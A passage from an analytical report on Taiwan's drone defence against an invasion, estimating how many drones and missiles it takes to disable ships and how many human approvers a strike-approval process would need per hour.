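The attacks would come in bursts. Each assault wave has 20 craft and takes an hour to unload, so one beach can receive about one wave an hour. During the final run, the defenders face all 20 craft in 10.8 minutes, a rate of 111 an hour, but the average over the full hour is only 20. A headquarters that staffed its approvals for the hourly average would have fewer than a fifth of the people it needed during the run and too many for the remaining 49 minutes.

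The PLA would have to send full assault waves of 20 craft to five beaches at once for 100 craft to make the final run in the same ten minutes. It rehearsed at three sites in August 2025, which would mean 60 craft at a time. If the waves reached different beaches at different times, the total number of targets at any moment would be steadier, but only a shared headquarters could take advantage of that. Drone teams that approve attacks on their own beach would still go from no targets to 20 and back to none.

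In the 28-hour cycle, ships that move together spend about nine hours within 80 km of Taiwan, then 19 hours farther away. The defenders could use those 19 hours to rest, move their launchers and lay new mines. Pettyjohn and Campbell want them to reseed the minefields each time the PLA clears a path, using drone boats, underwater drones, multirotor drones and rockets. Each new minefield would slow the next landing, and landing craft returning for more troops would have to pass through it too.

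The PLA would try to fill the lulls between crossings. Its doctrine calls for "rapid and continuous" landings, and it could send ferries while the navy's ships were reloading. But spreading out the crossings would give the defenders fewer ships to deal with at any one time. To overwhelm them, the PLA has to send its ships together and then wait for them to return. After the first day, losses and delays would make ships arrive in smaller, less regular groups, so the first crossing is likely to bring the most ships at once.

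### Weather and the drones

Rough weather also hampers the defence. Michael Bosack of the Parley Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that light, cheaply built drones cope badly with high winds and extreme temperatures. Steep seas can swamp a small drone boat or shake its camera so much that it loses its target. Storms affect larger aircraft too. When Typhoon Gaemi struck Taiwan in July 2024, PLA flights around the island fell to zero for three days.

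Wind restricts landing craft more than small drones, which favours the defenders. Makers typically rate small quadcopters for winds of up to 10 or 12 metres per second, while winds of about 7 metres per second are enough to raise waves that landing craft cannot safely handle. Taiwan could therefore fly its drones on most days when the PLA could land.

The fleet could exploit the weather further out. Large ships can cross in seas that would stop a landing craft, so the fleet might sail in the last hours of a gale and reach its stopping point as the wind dropped. The drone boats in the outer layer would then have to fight in the worst of the weather, so Pettyjohn and Campbell require the weapons for that layer to work in high sea states. The Snake Island Institute's *The Black Sea Blueprint for Taiwan*, a study of what Taiwan can learn from Ukraine's drone boats, treats bad weather as an opportunity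 for them. A low hull is harder to spot among waves, but that helps only if the boat can still steer and find a ship, which is hard for a small, cheap boat in the Strait.

Fog is the main exception to the rule that calm water helps both sides. It often forms in light winds, so the sea may be flat while people and cameras on shore can see almost nothing. The plan for the last 5 km depends on defenders seeing the landing craft. If visibility fell to 1 km, a craft at 15 knots would be in view for about two minutes before it landed, instead of nearly eleven. Radar would still detect the craft, but it would be much less help to an approver trying to tell it from a fishing boat.

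## How many drones it takes to disable a ship

The formula for approvals also uses *w*, the number of weapons it takes to disable each target. No fleet has faced a drone attack on the scale of Hellscape, so every value of *w* is an estimate. Pettyjohn and Campbell give one in a note to their plan, using a method from *A Question of Balance*, a 2009 study by David Shlapak and colleagues at RAND.

### Multiplying the chances

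A weapon disables a ship only if it works, gets through the defences and hits, strikes a ship that no other weapon has already hit, and does enough damage. The method puts a number on each of these chances and multiplies them:

ships disabled = weapons × works × hits × new ship × disables

Pettyjohn and Campbell apply this to a raid in the outer layer by 100 one-way attack drones and 50 Harpoon anti-ship cruise missiles. The drones resemble the Iranian Shahed, which Russia builds as the Geran. The missiles fly without satellite navigation or updates on where the ships have gone. For the drones, the two analysts assume low reliability and a small warhead:

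100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.5 ships

The missiles are more reliable and do more damage:

50 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 7.9 ships

The whole raid therefore disables about ten ships. At these rates, disabling one ship takes 40 drones, or six or seven missiles. Disabling 100 ships would take 4,000 drones if no missiles were used, or about ten mixed raids with a total of about 1,450 weapons, a third of them missiles.

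The total for the mixed raid is the sum of the two results. It leaves out any benefit from combining the weapons, which the analysts expect because a fleet that fires at the first ones to arrive is out of position for the next. It could also count a ship twice if a drone and a missile both disable it.

Missiles cause most of the damage in this raid, so a defender with enough of them would hardly need the drones, but even the United States has too few. Haddick, Montgomery and Harris (2024), in *Sink China's Navy*, count over a thousand possible ship targets in an invasion, while the US Air Force planned to buy only 488 of its best anti-ship missile, the LRASM. Bombers could fire all of them in twenty sorties. At the Harpoon's rate, the 488 missiles would disable 77 ships. The LRASM might do better because it can pick out a particular ship in a formation, but it would need to be 13 times as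 effective to disable every ship on the list. The US submarines available in the Pacific at any one time would add about 375 torpedoes, enough by the same estimate for scores of ships.

### How far off the estimates could be

Because the chances are multiplied together, an error in any one of them changes the total by the same factor. If one of the drones' chances is half as high as estimated, a drone-only defence needs twice as many drones. The estimate for a mixed raid is less sensitive to errors about drones and more sensitive to errors about missiles.

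| Weapons needed to disable 100 ships | Drones alone | Mixed raids |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 4,000 | 1,450 |
| One of the drones' chances doubles | 2,000 | 1,170 |
| One of the drones' chances halves | 8,000 | 1,640 |
| The missiles' chance of hitting doubles | 4,000 | 820 |
| One of the missiles' chances halves | 4,000 | 2,330 |
| Drones and missiles both hit half as often | 8,000 | 2,890 |

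Errors in the same direction compound. If each of the four probabilities for the drones were halved, disabling 100 ships would take 64,000 drones. So the estimate is accurate to within about a factor of two only if its errors roughly cancel out.

The chance of hitting a new ship is the easiest to improve on, because it must change during the battle. At the start every ship is new and few hits go to waste. Later many ships are out of action but still afloat, and on a drone's radar they look the same as working ones. Suppose that hits fall at random on a fleet of *S* ships, that none of them sinks, and that each hit on a working ship has the same 20 per cent chance of disabling it. To disable a share *f* of the fleet, the defence then needs

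drones = *S* × ln(1 ÷ (1 − *f*)) ÷ (works × hits × disables)

Disabling 50 ships in a fleet of 100 takes about 1,390 drones, or 28 per ship disabled. Disabling 90 takes about 4,600, or 51 per ship disabled. The flat figure of 40 is too high if the defence has to stop half the fleet and too low if it has to stop nearly all of it.

Hits would not be random. Most Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance steer by camera, which Pettyjohn and Campbell doubt would work over open water. They think Taiwan's long-range drones would need small radars that lock on to any ship. These drones would probably hit large ships and nearby ones more often. That would help Taiwan if the large ships are transports, but the ships nearest to Taiwan may well be escorts or decoys.

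The fleet's defences should also weaken as its ships run out of anti-aircraft missiles. If 50 escorts carried 40 each and fired two at every incoming weapon, they could engage 1,000 weapons. In a raid of 150, about 95 weapons work well enough to need shooting down, so the missiles would last for ten or eleven raids. By then the defenders would already have disabled their target of 100 ships. Some escorts would run out much sooner because they would face more attacks than others, but their guns and jammers would still work. A planner shouldn't count on missile shortages helping much in the early raids, which matter most.

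The four chances also depend on one another and on things that affect a whole raid at once. If drones fail independently, a raid of 100 with 50 per cent reliability will nearly always have between 40 and 60 working drones. A shared software fault or a new kind of jamming may make all 100 fail together. The average over many raids could be the same in both cases, but the defenders have only a few hours and cannot rely on the average. They would need to hold drones back for a second attack in case a raid failed.

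### What happened in combat

Ukraine's attacks on Russian ships in the Black Sea offer a comparison. In April 2022, by Ukraine's account, two Neptune cruise missiles hit and sank the cruiser *Moskva*. In February 2024, about ten Ukrainian drone boats attacked the missile corvette *Ivanovets*, and six hit and sank it. Two missiles is far fewer than six per ship, and about ten drone boats is far fewer than 40 aerial drones.

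Drone boats have an advantage over aerial drones because they carry more explosive and strike at the waterline. Pettyjohn and Campbell want each boat to carry at least 180 kg of explosive, compared with 50 to 100 kg on a long-range aerial drone, and think such boats might sink even large warships. But the *Ivanovets* was a small ship without escorts, and Ukraine has had good reason to publicise its successes and keep quiet about failed raids. Ten boats per ship is therefore probably a low estimate for a defended fleet.

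The record of aerial drones against warships is poor. From late 2023 to early 2025 the Houthis in Yemen repeatedly launched drones and missiles at American warships without hitting one. They usually sent a few at a time, so a raid of 150 could well do better. The outer-layer estimate, in which 25 per cent of drones both work and hit a ship, may also be too high, because Ukraine's air force has often reported stopping more than 80 per cent of the Shahed-type drones that Russia launches. The Ukrainian figure includes decoys, and defenders on land have more time to shoot, but a moving ship is harder to hit than a power station.

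The evidence on first-person-view drones is better and about as discouraging. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a Ukrainian drone team, wrote in War on the Rocks later that year that 43 per cent of its sorties hit the intended target, or 20 to 30 per cent counting missions the team had to call off. Most of the successful sorties struck something that another weapon had already hit, which is the kind of overkill the RAND method is meant to account for.

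These figures are fairly close to the 25 per cent in the outer-layer estimate, though they come from a land war in which the targets seldom had much to shoot back with. Better terminal guidance could raise them a great deal. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, which would cut the drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. Much of that evidence comes from the people who build and use the systems, and camera guidance is easier over still land with visible landmarks than over water. Even so, a defence that gave its drones more autonomy would need fewer of them, and so fewer approvals if people approved each one.

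### Landing craft

A landing craft is an easier target than a warship because it has only guns and shoulder-fired missiles, with no long-range air defence, and can absorb less damage. Pettyjohn and Campbell propose attacking landing craft in the middle layer with salvos of 15 to 20 drones that arrive together or in quick succession. They do not make clear whether a salvo is meant for one craft or for a stretch of the column.

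The figure makes more sense as a number per craft than as a number for a whole wave, unless the drones are far more accurate than those in the outer layer. If each drone has a 50 per cent chance of working and a 50 per cent chance of hitting, as above, and half the hits disable the craft, its chance of success is 12.5 per cent. A salvo of 15 would then disable a single craft 87 per cent of the time, and a salvo of 20 would do so 93 per cent of the time. The same salvo spread over a wave of 20 craft would disable only about two of them.

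Salvos waste drones, because any that arrive after the decisive hit achieve nothing. Sending 15 at a time works out at 17 drones for every craft disabled. If the defenders sent one drone at a time and stopped once the craft was disabled, they would need eight on average, about half as many. But somebody would have to look at the craft after each attack and decide whether to send another, and in the last 5 km they would have less than eleven minutes to do this. Mines could give them more time further out.

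The warheads on first-person-view drones weigh only a few kilograms, so 50 per cent may overstate their chance of disabling a landing craft. The laser-guided rockets in the plan cost US$15,000 to US$20,000 each, and its short-range missile, a ground-launched anti-ship version of the Hellfire, costs US$50,000 to US$100,000. Disabling a craft would probably take several rockets but only one or two Hellfires.

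A wooden or thin-hulled fishing boat should take no more drones to disable than a landing craft. At eight drones per boat, stopping the 1,400 vessels in the high case would take 11,200 drones, not the 56,000 that the warship figure implies.

### Taiwan's stock of drones

In the middle case the defenders have to disable 200 vessels, which takes 8,000 drones at 40 per vessel. If they cannot tell transports from other vessels, they have to disable 725, which takes 29,000 drones. Mixed raids would reduce the 8,000 to about 2,900 weapons, but 960 of those would be cruise missiles. In 2020 the United States approved the sale of up to 400 Harpoons to Taiwan, enough for eight raids and about 80 ships if every missile arrived in time and survived the bombardment. Taiwan also makes its own Hsiung Feng missiles, though Pettyjohn and Campbell describe its stocks of long-range anti-ship missiles as limited.

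In May 2026 Taiwan had fewer than 10,000 combat-relevant drones, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan Cuts Drone Budget by 38 Percent* (2026). Most of them probably could not reach a ship 60 km out, or damage it much if they did, so the number usable against ships was probably well below the 8,000 for the middle case. Pettyjohn and Campbell found that Taiwan's military mainly plans to use drones for scouting and targeting, with some short-range attacks on troops and armour.

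Taiwan's factories can now make far more than the 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year that the two analysts cite. In the first quarter of 2026, Taiwan shipped 136,010 finished drones to Europe, mostly through Czechia and Poland on their way to Ukraine, according to Domino Theory's *Defense budget delays are disaster for Taiwan's drone industry* (2026). At that pace, exports would pass 500,000 a year, nearly three times the official production target of 180,000 for 2028.

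But we can learn little about ship-killing drones from the export figures. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that Taiwan exported 107,433 drones in 2025 and that Premier Cho Jung-tai put their value at NT$2.95 billion. That averages about NT$27,000 each, or less than US$900, which is the price of a small short-range drone. Factories that make these in bulk could supply drones for the last 5 km, but they would need different engines, warheads and radars to make drones for the outer layer.

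The government does want to buy more drones for its own forces. Liao and Wang report in *Taiwan ramps up drone procurement in 2026, testing mass-production capacity* that the defence ministry was preparing to order nearly 50,000 drones from 2026. In June the cabinet proposed a bill worth NT$210 billion over six years, which would have paid for 208,200 coastal attack drones, 1,446 reconnaissance drones and 1,320 small attack boats, according to The Online Citizen's *Executive Yuan approves NT$210 billion special bill to procure domestic drones* (2026). At ten boats per ship, the boats alone might disable 132 ships.

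Dividing the whole sum by the number of attack drones gives a maximum of about NT$1 million (US$32,000) per drone, over thirty times the average export price. Forty drones would cost under US$1.3 million, while Haddick and colleagues put the price of a single LRASM at US$3.25 million. A drone with a 300 km range and a radar might cost several times more than a coastal one, but drones would still be the cheaper way to disable a ship, since that takes more than one missile too.

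Taiwan's parties have not agreed on how to pay for drones. In May the opposition, which controls the legislature, took domestic drone production out of a larger defence package and capped the package at NT$780 billion (Focus Taiwan, 2026). On 27 August it passed its own drone act in place of the cabinet's bill, by 60 votes to 50. Under the act, the government is in principle to set aside NT$40 billion a year for six years from the ordinary budget. The opposition's reasoning, according to Focus Taiwan, is that drones change too fast for a long special budget. Defence minister Wellington Koo had argued the opposite in March, on the grounds that firms will not build production lines unless they can count on steady orders, according to Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University.

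The act's NT$240 billion is more than the cabinet asked for, so the dispute is mostly about how certain the funding is. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan drone bill dispute leaves NT$240 billion procurement plan in limbo*, describes the whole framework as uncertain. A week later the cabinet sought another NT$145.7 billion for drones and missiles together in 2026 (Singsit, 2026, *Taiwan seeks $4.6bn supplementary defence budget for drones, missiles*). If the money comes through at the rate the cabinet planned, Taiwan would add about 35,000 attack drones a year. It could then have enough for the middle case within a year or two, at least close to shore, though the outer layer would take longer.

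### Launch crews

A large stock helps only if the defenders can launch it while the ships are in reach. A 30 km column would take two and a half hours to pass through the outer layer, so ten mixed raids in that time would mean one every 15 minutes, or about 600 launches an hour. If each truck carries five drones, a raid needs 20 trucks. If a truck then needs an hour to reload and move, four groups of 20 would have to take turns. Eighty trucks is a modest number for an army, but the PLA would be hunting them throughout, and the missiles would need their own launchers.

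The last 5 km is harder. Sending 15 drones at each craft in a wave of 20 means flying 300 drones in less than eleven minutes. A fast first-person-view drone covers 5 km in two minutes at 150 km/h. If each flight takes five minutes, including launching, searching and attacking, a pilot could fly two drones in that time, so the beach would need 150 pilots. Pilots with such short-range drones cannot help at a beach 50 km away. Easton's book counts 14 beaches suited to a large landing, and covering them all would take 2,100 pilots. If the PLA came ashore at three of them, only 450 of those pilots would see any landing craft.

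No reliable public figure exists for how many such pilots Taiwan has. The defence ministry has opened a drone training centre in Tainan, but Pettyjohn and Campbell found that it mostly teaches basic flying. With 50 pilots at a beach instead of 150, the defenders could launch 100 drones at a wave, five per craft, and would disable about half of the craft. Rockets and missiles would help, since a Hellfire flies 5 km in 11 seconds and its crew can target another craft almost at once.

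Launch capacity therefore limits how many approvals the defenders can use. If each drone needs human approval, 50 pilots can use only 100 approvals during the run, even with 10,000 drones stored behind the beach. They could make more requests than that, because a pilot who is refused still has the drone and can ask about another boat.

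## Approvals per hour and the people needed to give them

No published plan for defending Taiwan includes the number of approvals an hour it would need. The rates below are calculated from the earlier estimates of targets, hours and weapons, and doubling one of those estimates doubles or halves the rate. The rate depends far more on what one approval covers, so the same attack can require seven approvals an hour or a thousand.

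### The outer layer

A fleet that sails close together at 15 knots crosses the 40 km of the outer layer in 1.44 hours. Disabling 100 of its ships there takes about 4,000 drones, or ten mixed raids with a total of about 1,450 drones and cruise missiles. If every weapon needs its own approval, the rates are

drones alone: 4,000 ÷ 1.44 = about 2,800 approvals per hour

mixed raids: 1,450 ÷ 1.44 = about 1,000 approvals per hour

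If one approval covers a whole raid, the mixed attack needs only seven an hour, or one every eight or nine minutes.

A fleet in a 30 km column takes two and a half hours to pass, which lowers the three rates to about 1,600, 580 and four approvals an hour. The rates rise with a larger fleet. The middle case would then take 8,000 drones and 5,600 approvals an hour. Defenders who could not tell transports from other vessels would need 29,000 drones and 20,000 approvals an hour, or more than five every second. At that rate, Taiwan's present stock of drones would run out within half an hour.

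Approving each raid instead of each drone, at 2,800 drones an hour, would give up very little human judgement. In the plan by Pettyjohn and Campbell, crews launch the outer-layer weapons with only a rough idea of where the fleet is, and the weapons attack any ship they meet. Singling out amphibious ships or destroyers would require live tracks and long-range communications, which the two analysts advise Taiwan not to count on. An officer approving drones one at a time before launch would therefore have the same information about every drone's target. The officer's decision should change only if the situation does, for example if the fleet turns back or a neutral ship strays into the area, and the eight minutes between raids are enough time to check for that.

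Approving each drone would be more useful after it had found a ship and sent back a picture. There would also be fewer requests, at most 2,000, or 1,400 an hour, because half of the 4,000 drones fail under the assumptions used above. The fleet would shoot down some of the rest before they could send anything. But approval at this stage requires a radio link that works close to the fleet, where jamming is likely to be heavy.

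Better sensors could let people approve attacks ship by ship. David Ochmanek, a RAND analyst and former Pentagon official, has long argued for a "sensing and targeting grid", a network of many cheap drones and other sensors across the battlefield. In *Determining the Military Capabilities Most Needed to Counter China and Russia*, Ochmanek (2022) says the grid should identify and track ships and send the information to operations centres. If the links to those centres fail for a time, the grid should nominate targets and guide weapons to them by itself. With such a grid, approving attacks on 100 ships one by one in 1.44 hours would require about 70 approvals an hour.

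The grid could also increase the number of approvals needed. Ochmanek told Manea (2025), in *Interview with David Ochmanek*, that the grid could update weapons in flight as their targets moved. A weapon should not need another approval to keep following the same ship, but it might need one to switch to a different ship. If each of the 1,450 weapons in the mixed raids switched ships once, and each switch needed approval, the defenders would need 2,000 approvals an hour instead of 1,000.

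### The last 5 km

A wave of 20 landing craft covers the last 5 km in about ten minutes, so one approval per craft means a rate of 120 an hour for those ten minutes. The salvos of 15 to 20 drones in the Hellscape plan are meant for the middle layer. If the defenders used as many against each craft near the beach, they would fly 300 to 400 drones in the same ten minutes. If each drone needed its own approval, the rate would be 1,800 to 2,400 an hour.

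| Beaches attacked at once | Landing craft | Approvals per hour, one per craft | Approvals per hour, one per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 120 | 1,800–2,400 |
| 3 | 60 | 360 | 5,400–7,200 |
| 5 | 100 | 600 | 9,000–12,000 |

The right-hand column assumes that each beach has at least 150 pilots. With only 50 pilots, a beach would need at most 600 approvals an hour.

Approving each craft makes more sense here than approving each ship in the outer layer, because the defenders can see the target and check that it is a landing craft and not a fishing boat. Approving every drone sent at that craft adds less, since the target is the same each time. It mainly saves drones, by letting the defenders stop the attack once the craft is disabled.

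Salvos of five would achieve most of that saving with far fewer approvals. If each drone again has a 12.5 per cent chance of disabling a craft and a flight takes five minutes, the defenders could send five drones at each of the 20 craft, then five more at each craft that is still moving. They would disable about 15 craft with about 150 drones and 30 approvals. Sending 15 drones at each craft in a single salvo would disable about 17 but use 300 drones. However, two five-minute flights fill the whole ten minutes, so the approvals would have to be almost instant or the flights shorter.

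### What American officials have asked for

No public official document appears to specify how many ships American forces must sink per hour. In March 2023 General Kenneth Wilsbach, then commander of US Pacific Air Forces, called sinking Chinese ships the main task in a war over the Strait, the Taipei Times reported. His statement doesn't include a rate, but a few others provide enough information to calculate one.

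According to Liu in the South China Morning Post, Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defence, suggested in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2020 that Chinese leaders might hesitate if American forces could credibly threaten to sink all of China's vessels in the South China Sea within 72 hours. Flournoy was writing about the South China Sea rather than the Taiwan Strait, and didn't specify a number of ships. If there were 300, the rate would be about four ships an hour, or 170 drones an hour at 40 drones per ship.

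In the RAND testimony *Countering China's Military Strategy in the Indo-Pacific Region*, Lee (2024) told a commission that advises Congress that about 1,000 anti-ship weapons might destroy the invasion force if they were aimed at the right targets most of the time. Lee expects several hundred ships to form the core of the force. For 300 ships, 1,000 weapons would be about three per ship, roughly half the six or seven Harpoons per ship in the outer-layer estimate. Most of the difference is probably due to targeting, because those Harpoons receive no target updates in flight. Good sensors would therefore reduce the number of approvals as well as the number of missiles.

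Ochmanek thinks the decisive phase of the war, when those weapons would be used, could be over in about ten days, a figure he takes from RAND's 2009 study. According to Defense Priorities, Admiral Paparo wanted thousands of uncrewed systems to gain him a month.

The table converts the figures in these statements to weapons per hour. The last column gives the rate if the defenders can attack only during the nine hours in every 28 when the ships are within 80 km of Taiwan.

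| Statement | Weapons | Period | Hourly average | Average while ships are in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flournoy, with 300 ships and 40 drones per ship assumed | 12,000 | 72 hours | 167 | 519 |
| Lee's weapons over Ochmanek's ten days | 1,000 | 240 hours | 4 | 13 |
| Paparo, with 10,000 drones assumed | 10,000 | 720 hours | 14 | 43 |

All of these rates are well below the 1,000 an hour for mixed raids on the first crossing, mainly because the attacks are spread over several crossings. If Lee's 1,000 weapons all had to strike during the fleet's first passage through the outer layer, the rate would be about 700 an hour.

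The same analysts give good reasons to focus on that first crossing. In RAND's *A New Approach for the U.S. Armed Forces* (2024), Ochmanek describes wargames in which the American side spent days trying and failing to suppress China's air defences while China landed 100,000 people. He concludes that American forces must find and attack the invasion force from the start of the war, and that they might have only five days beforehand to get into position. Lee likewise says a strategy of stopping the invasion outright has to work within weeks, if not days. A planner who took the hourly averages as a requirement would prepare for a much slower battle than these analysts expect.

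American bombers would also need fewer approvals than Taiwanese drones. If 20 sorties can carry the 488 LRASM missiles in the US Air Force's plans, each bomber carries about 24. At that rate, 41 sorties could fire Lee's 1,000 weapons, with one approval for each bomber's load.

### How many approvers

The earlier staffing formula is easier to use here with the decision time in seconds:

approvers needed = (approvals per hour × seconds per approval) ÷ (3,600 × utilisation)

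The main evidence on how busy an approver can be comes from an experiment that Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published in *Human Factors* in 2007. In it, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets while also doing other tasks. Performance fell markedly with 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain proposed that performance is likely to fall when utilisation, the share of time an operator is busy, exceeds 70 per cent. That figure is reasonable for planning, but it is not an established limit for approvers, because approving attacks is a different job from redirecting missiles.

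At 70 per cent, the formula gives these numbers of approvers, rounded up:

| Attack and unit of approval | Approvals per hour | 10 seconds each | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 300 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer layer, mixed, by raid | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One beach, by craft | 120 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Outer layer, mixed, by weapon | 1,000 | 4 | 12 | 24 | 120 |
| One beach, 15 drones per craft, by drone | 1,800 | 8 | 22 | 43 | 215 |
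| Outer layer, drones alone, by drone | 2,800 | 12 | 34 | 67 | 334 |
| Three beaches, 15 drones per craft, by drone | 5,400 | 22 | 65 | 129 | 643 |

Ten seconds allows a glance at a picture, and 300 seconds allows a short discussion with a superior or a lawyer. Which column to use depends on how long people take to decide and how many mistakes they make when they hurry.

If each decision takes a minute or less, these are small numbers of people for an army. Taiwan would need many more people to launch the weapons than to approve them. Ten mixed raids in 1.44 hours would take about 140 trucks, each launching five drones an hour. Having each truck's commander approve its drones one by one, at 30 seconds each, would add two and a half minutes to each load of five. At the beach, 22 approvers would work alongside about 150 pilots.

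Giving 140 truck commanders that authority would be a form of pre-delegation, though a person would still make every decision. An army that reserved approval for senior officers would find it much harder to provide 34 approvers. It would also have to protect them, because the PLA plans to strike headquarters early. A second team at another site would double the number of approvers needed, and relief shifts for later crossings would raise it further. Even so, a shortage of people is a weak reason for letting weapons choose their own targets, at least when each decision takes a minute or less.

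If each decision takes five minutes, hiring more approvers doesn't solve the problem. Fifteen approvers could in principle handle 120 requests an hour at one beach. But each craft would be halfway through its final run before an attack on it was approved, and the drone's five-minute flight would take up the other half.

### Why averages mislead

The staffing formula only ensures that approvers can keep up on average. It doesn't give how long a request waits, which depends on how unevenly requests arrive. In 1917, Agner Krarup Erlang, an engineer at the Copenhagen Telephone Company, worked out the standard way to calculate this wait for callers trying to get a telephone line. Call centres still use his result, known as Erlang C, to decide how many people to employ.

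Let *n* be the number of approvers and *a* the workload, which is requests per hour times minutes per decision, divided by 60. A workload of 2 would keep two people busy all the time. Define

*B* = (*aⁿ* ÷ *n*!) × *n* ÷ (*n* − *a*)

*S* = 1 + *a* + *a*² ÷ 2! + … + *aⁿ*⁻¹ ÷ (*n* − 1)!

Then, with *m* again the average minutes per decision,

chance that a request has to wait = *B* ÷ (*S* + *B*)

chance that it waits longer than *t* minutes = *B* ÷ (*S* + *B*) × e^(−(*n* − *a*)*t* ÷ *m*)

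One beach with 120 requests an hour and an average decision time of one minute has a workload of 2. With three approvers, *B* is 4 and *S* is 5, so four requests in nine have to wait. About 16 per cent of all requests wait longer than a minute.

| Approvers | Utilisation | Requests that wait at all | Requests that wait over a minute | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | nearly all | nearly all, as the queue keeps growing | no limit |
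| 3 | 67% | 44% | 16% | 27 seconds |
| 4 | 50% | 17% | 2.4% | 5 seconds |
| 5 | 40% | 6% | 0.3% | 1 second |

Three approvers stay below the 70 per cent utilisation limit, but one request in six still waits more than a minute. Delays are much less common in large teams at the same utilisation. If 34 approvers shared the outer layer's 2,800 requests an hour and spent an average of 30 seconds on each, only about 3 per cent of requests would wait at all. A small team on a beach therefore needs more spare time per person than a large team in a headquarters to keep delays equally rare.

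The effect of waiting for approval depends on how safely the weapon can wait and how much time there is to strike. Penney, a fellow at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, writes that F-16s in the Middle East could circle in a kill box for hours until the air commander authorised them to fire. Over Taiwan, with contested communications and strong Chinese air defences, that would probably get them shot down. A drone still on its truck can wait much more safely, but for strikes on the beach, a one-minute wait uses a tenth of the time available.

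Erlang's formula also assumes that requests arrive independently, as telephone calls usually do, but landing craft arrive together. If all 20 craft come into view at the same moment and each decision takes exactly a minute, three approvers need seven of the ten minutes to decide on them all. Fourteen of the 20 requests (70 per cent, instead of 16 per cent) wait longer than a minute. The last drones would have only three minutes left to launch, find their targets and hit them.

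The beach needs four approvers to finish the approvals by the fifth minute and leave five minutes for the flight. If each of 300 drones needs its own approval, the beach needs 60 approvers, compared with the 43 in the staffing table. Approving each drone at the beach therefore strains a human staff more than any other arrangement, and the extra approvals add little judgement.

The defenders could also start approving attacks earlier. Landing craft that leave their ships 20 km out take 43 minutes to reach the beach. If a scouting drone can show them to an approver, one person could approve attacks on all 20 craft in 20 minutes, before any of them comes within 5 km of the beach. Somebody would have to keep track of which craft were which, but each approval would still apply to a particular craft, unlike the approval for a kill box.

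Sharing approvers between beaches helps only if the landing craft don't all arrive at once. Suppose three beaches have three approvers each. If requests arrive at random, putting all nine approvers in one team cuts the share of requests that wait more than a minute from 16 per cent to 1 per cent. If the waves arrive at different times, the shared team can handle the requests for a wave of 20 craft in three minutes. But if 60 craft reach the three beaches together, the shared team needs seven minutes, the same as separate teams. Sharing would also depend on communications between the beaches, which the PLA would try to cut.

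The outer layer would have peaks too, partly because of Taiwan's air defences. The PLA could fly at least 100 fighter sorties every two hours to hunt for launchers. Pettyjohn and Campbell want Taiwan's mobile anti-aircraft crews to stay hidden most of the time and fire during strikes on the fleet, giving launch crews short periods of relative safety. If those periods added up to a quarter of the 1.44 hours, all ten raids would have to leave within 22 minutes, about one every two minutes. One officer could still approve them if each raid needed only one approval. If each weapon needed its own approval during those 22 minutes, the rate would be 4,000 approvals an hour, which would require 48 approvers at 30 seconds per approval.

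The defenders choose when to launch a raid on the fleet, so officers can approve it while crews are still loading the trucks and withdraw the approval if the fleet changes course. The PLA chooses when to land on the beach, so the defenders must either have enough approvers ready for a full wave or approve the attacks before the landing craft arrive.

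## How fast and how accurately people approve strikes

The staffing table allows between ten seconds and five minutes for each decision. Armies rarely publish how long their approvals take, but they do publish how many targets they strike. Those counts are an imperfect guide to approval speed, because a commander may approve a strike a month before it happens, and several people usually work on a target before anyone approves an attack on it.

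### The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps made the best-documented attempt to speed up approvals. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the corps adopted the Maven Smart System. This software gathers data from satellites, drones and other sensors, marks possible targets, and passes strike requests up the chain of command. In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, soldiers identified and located targets, removed those they could not lawfully attack, ranked the rest and assigned them to firing units.

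About 20 people in these exercises matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. That doesn't mean each person decided a hundred times faster, because software may have taken over much of the data collection. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran the Maven project, has said that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* On those figures, software that did all the collecting would let one person do the work of 33 without analysing any faster.

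The corps's success led Army leaders to hope that units could make 1,000 good decisions an hour. Some of those would be decisions to dismiss a target, so units would carry out fewer than 1,000 strikes an hour. The goal was still a "new vision" when Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency ran much of the Maven programme, described it at a conference in May 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). No unit appears to have publicly demonstrated that rate.

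The goal is conceivable, since 20 people who did nothing but approve or reject strikes would each have 72 seconds per decision, or 50 seconds at 70 per cent utilisation. But most people in a targeting cell do other jobs, such as locating targets or matching them to weapons. If only five could approve strikes, each would have less than 13 seconds per decision at the same utilisation.

The US Air Force's DASH experiments compare people and software at a different part of the work, planning, such as how to protect a disabled ship. Henley's (2025) *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* reports that in the second experiment, in 2025, software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as teams without it. The third experiment took place that September, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.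 Software there made plans up to 90 per cent faster than traditional methods. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the best program's plans were 97 per cent valid and that at least one program made fewer errors than the human planners.

These results don't show how fast a person can approve a plan, and having 30 times as many options could even slow the approver down. They are still encouraging for the outer layer. Ten mixed raids in 1.44 hours would need about seven plans an hour, which would give an approver about eight minutes to check each one. If 3 per cent of the plans were invalid, the approver would see an invalid one about every five hours.

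### Strike rates in Iran

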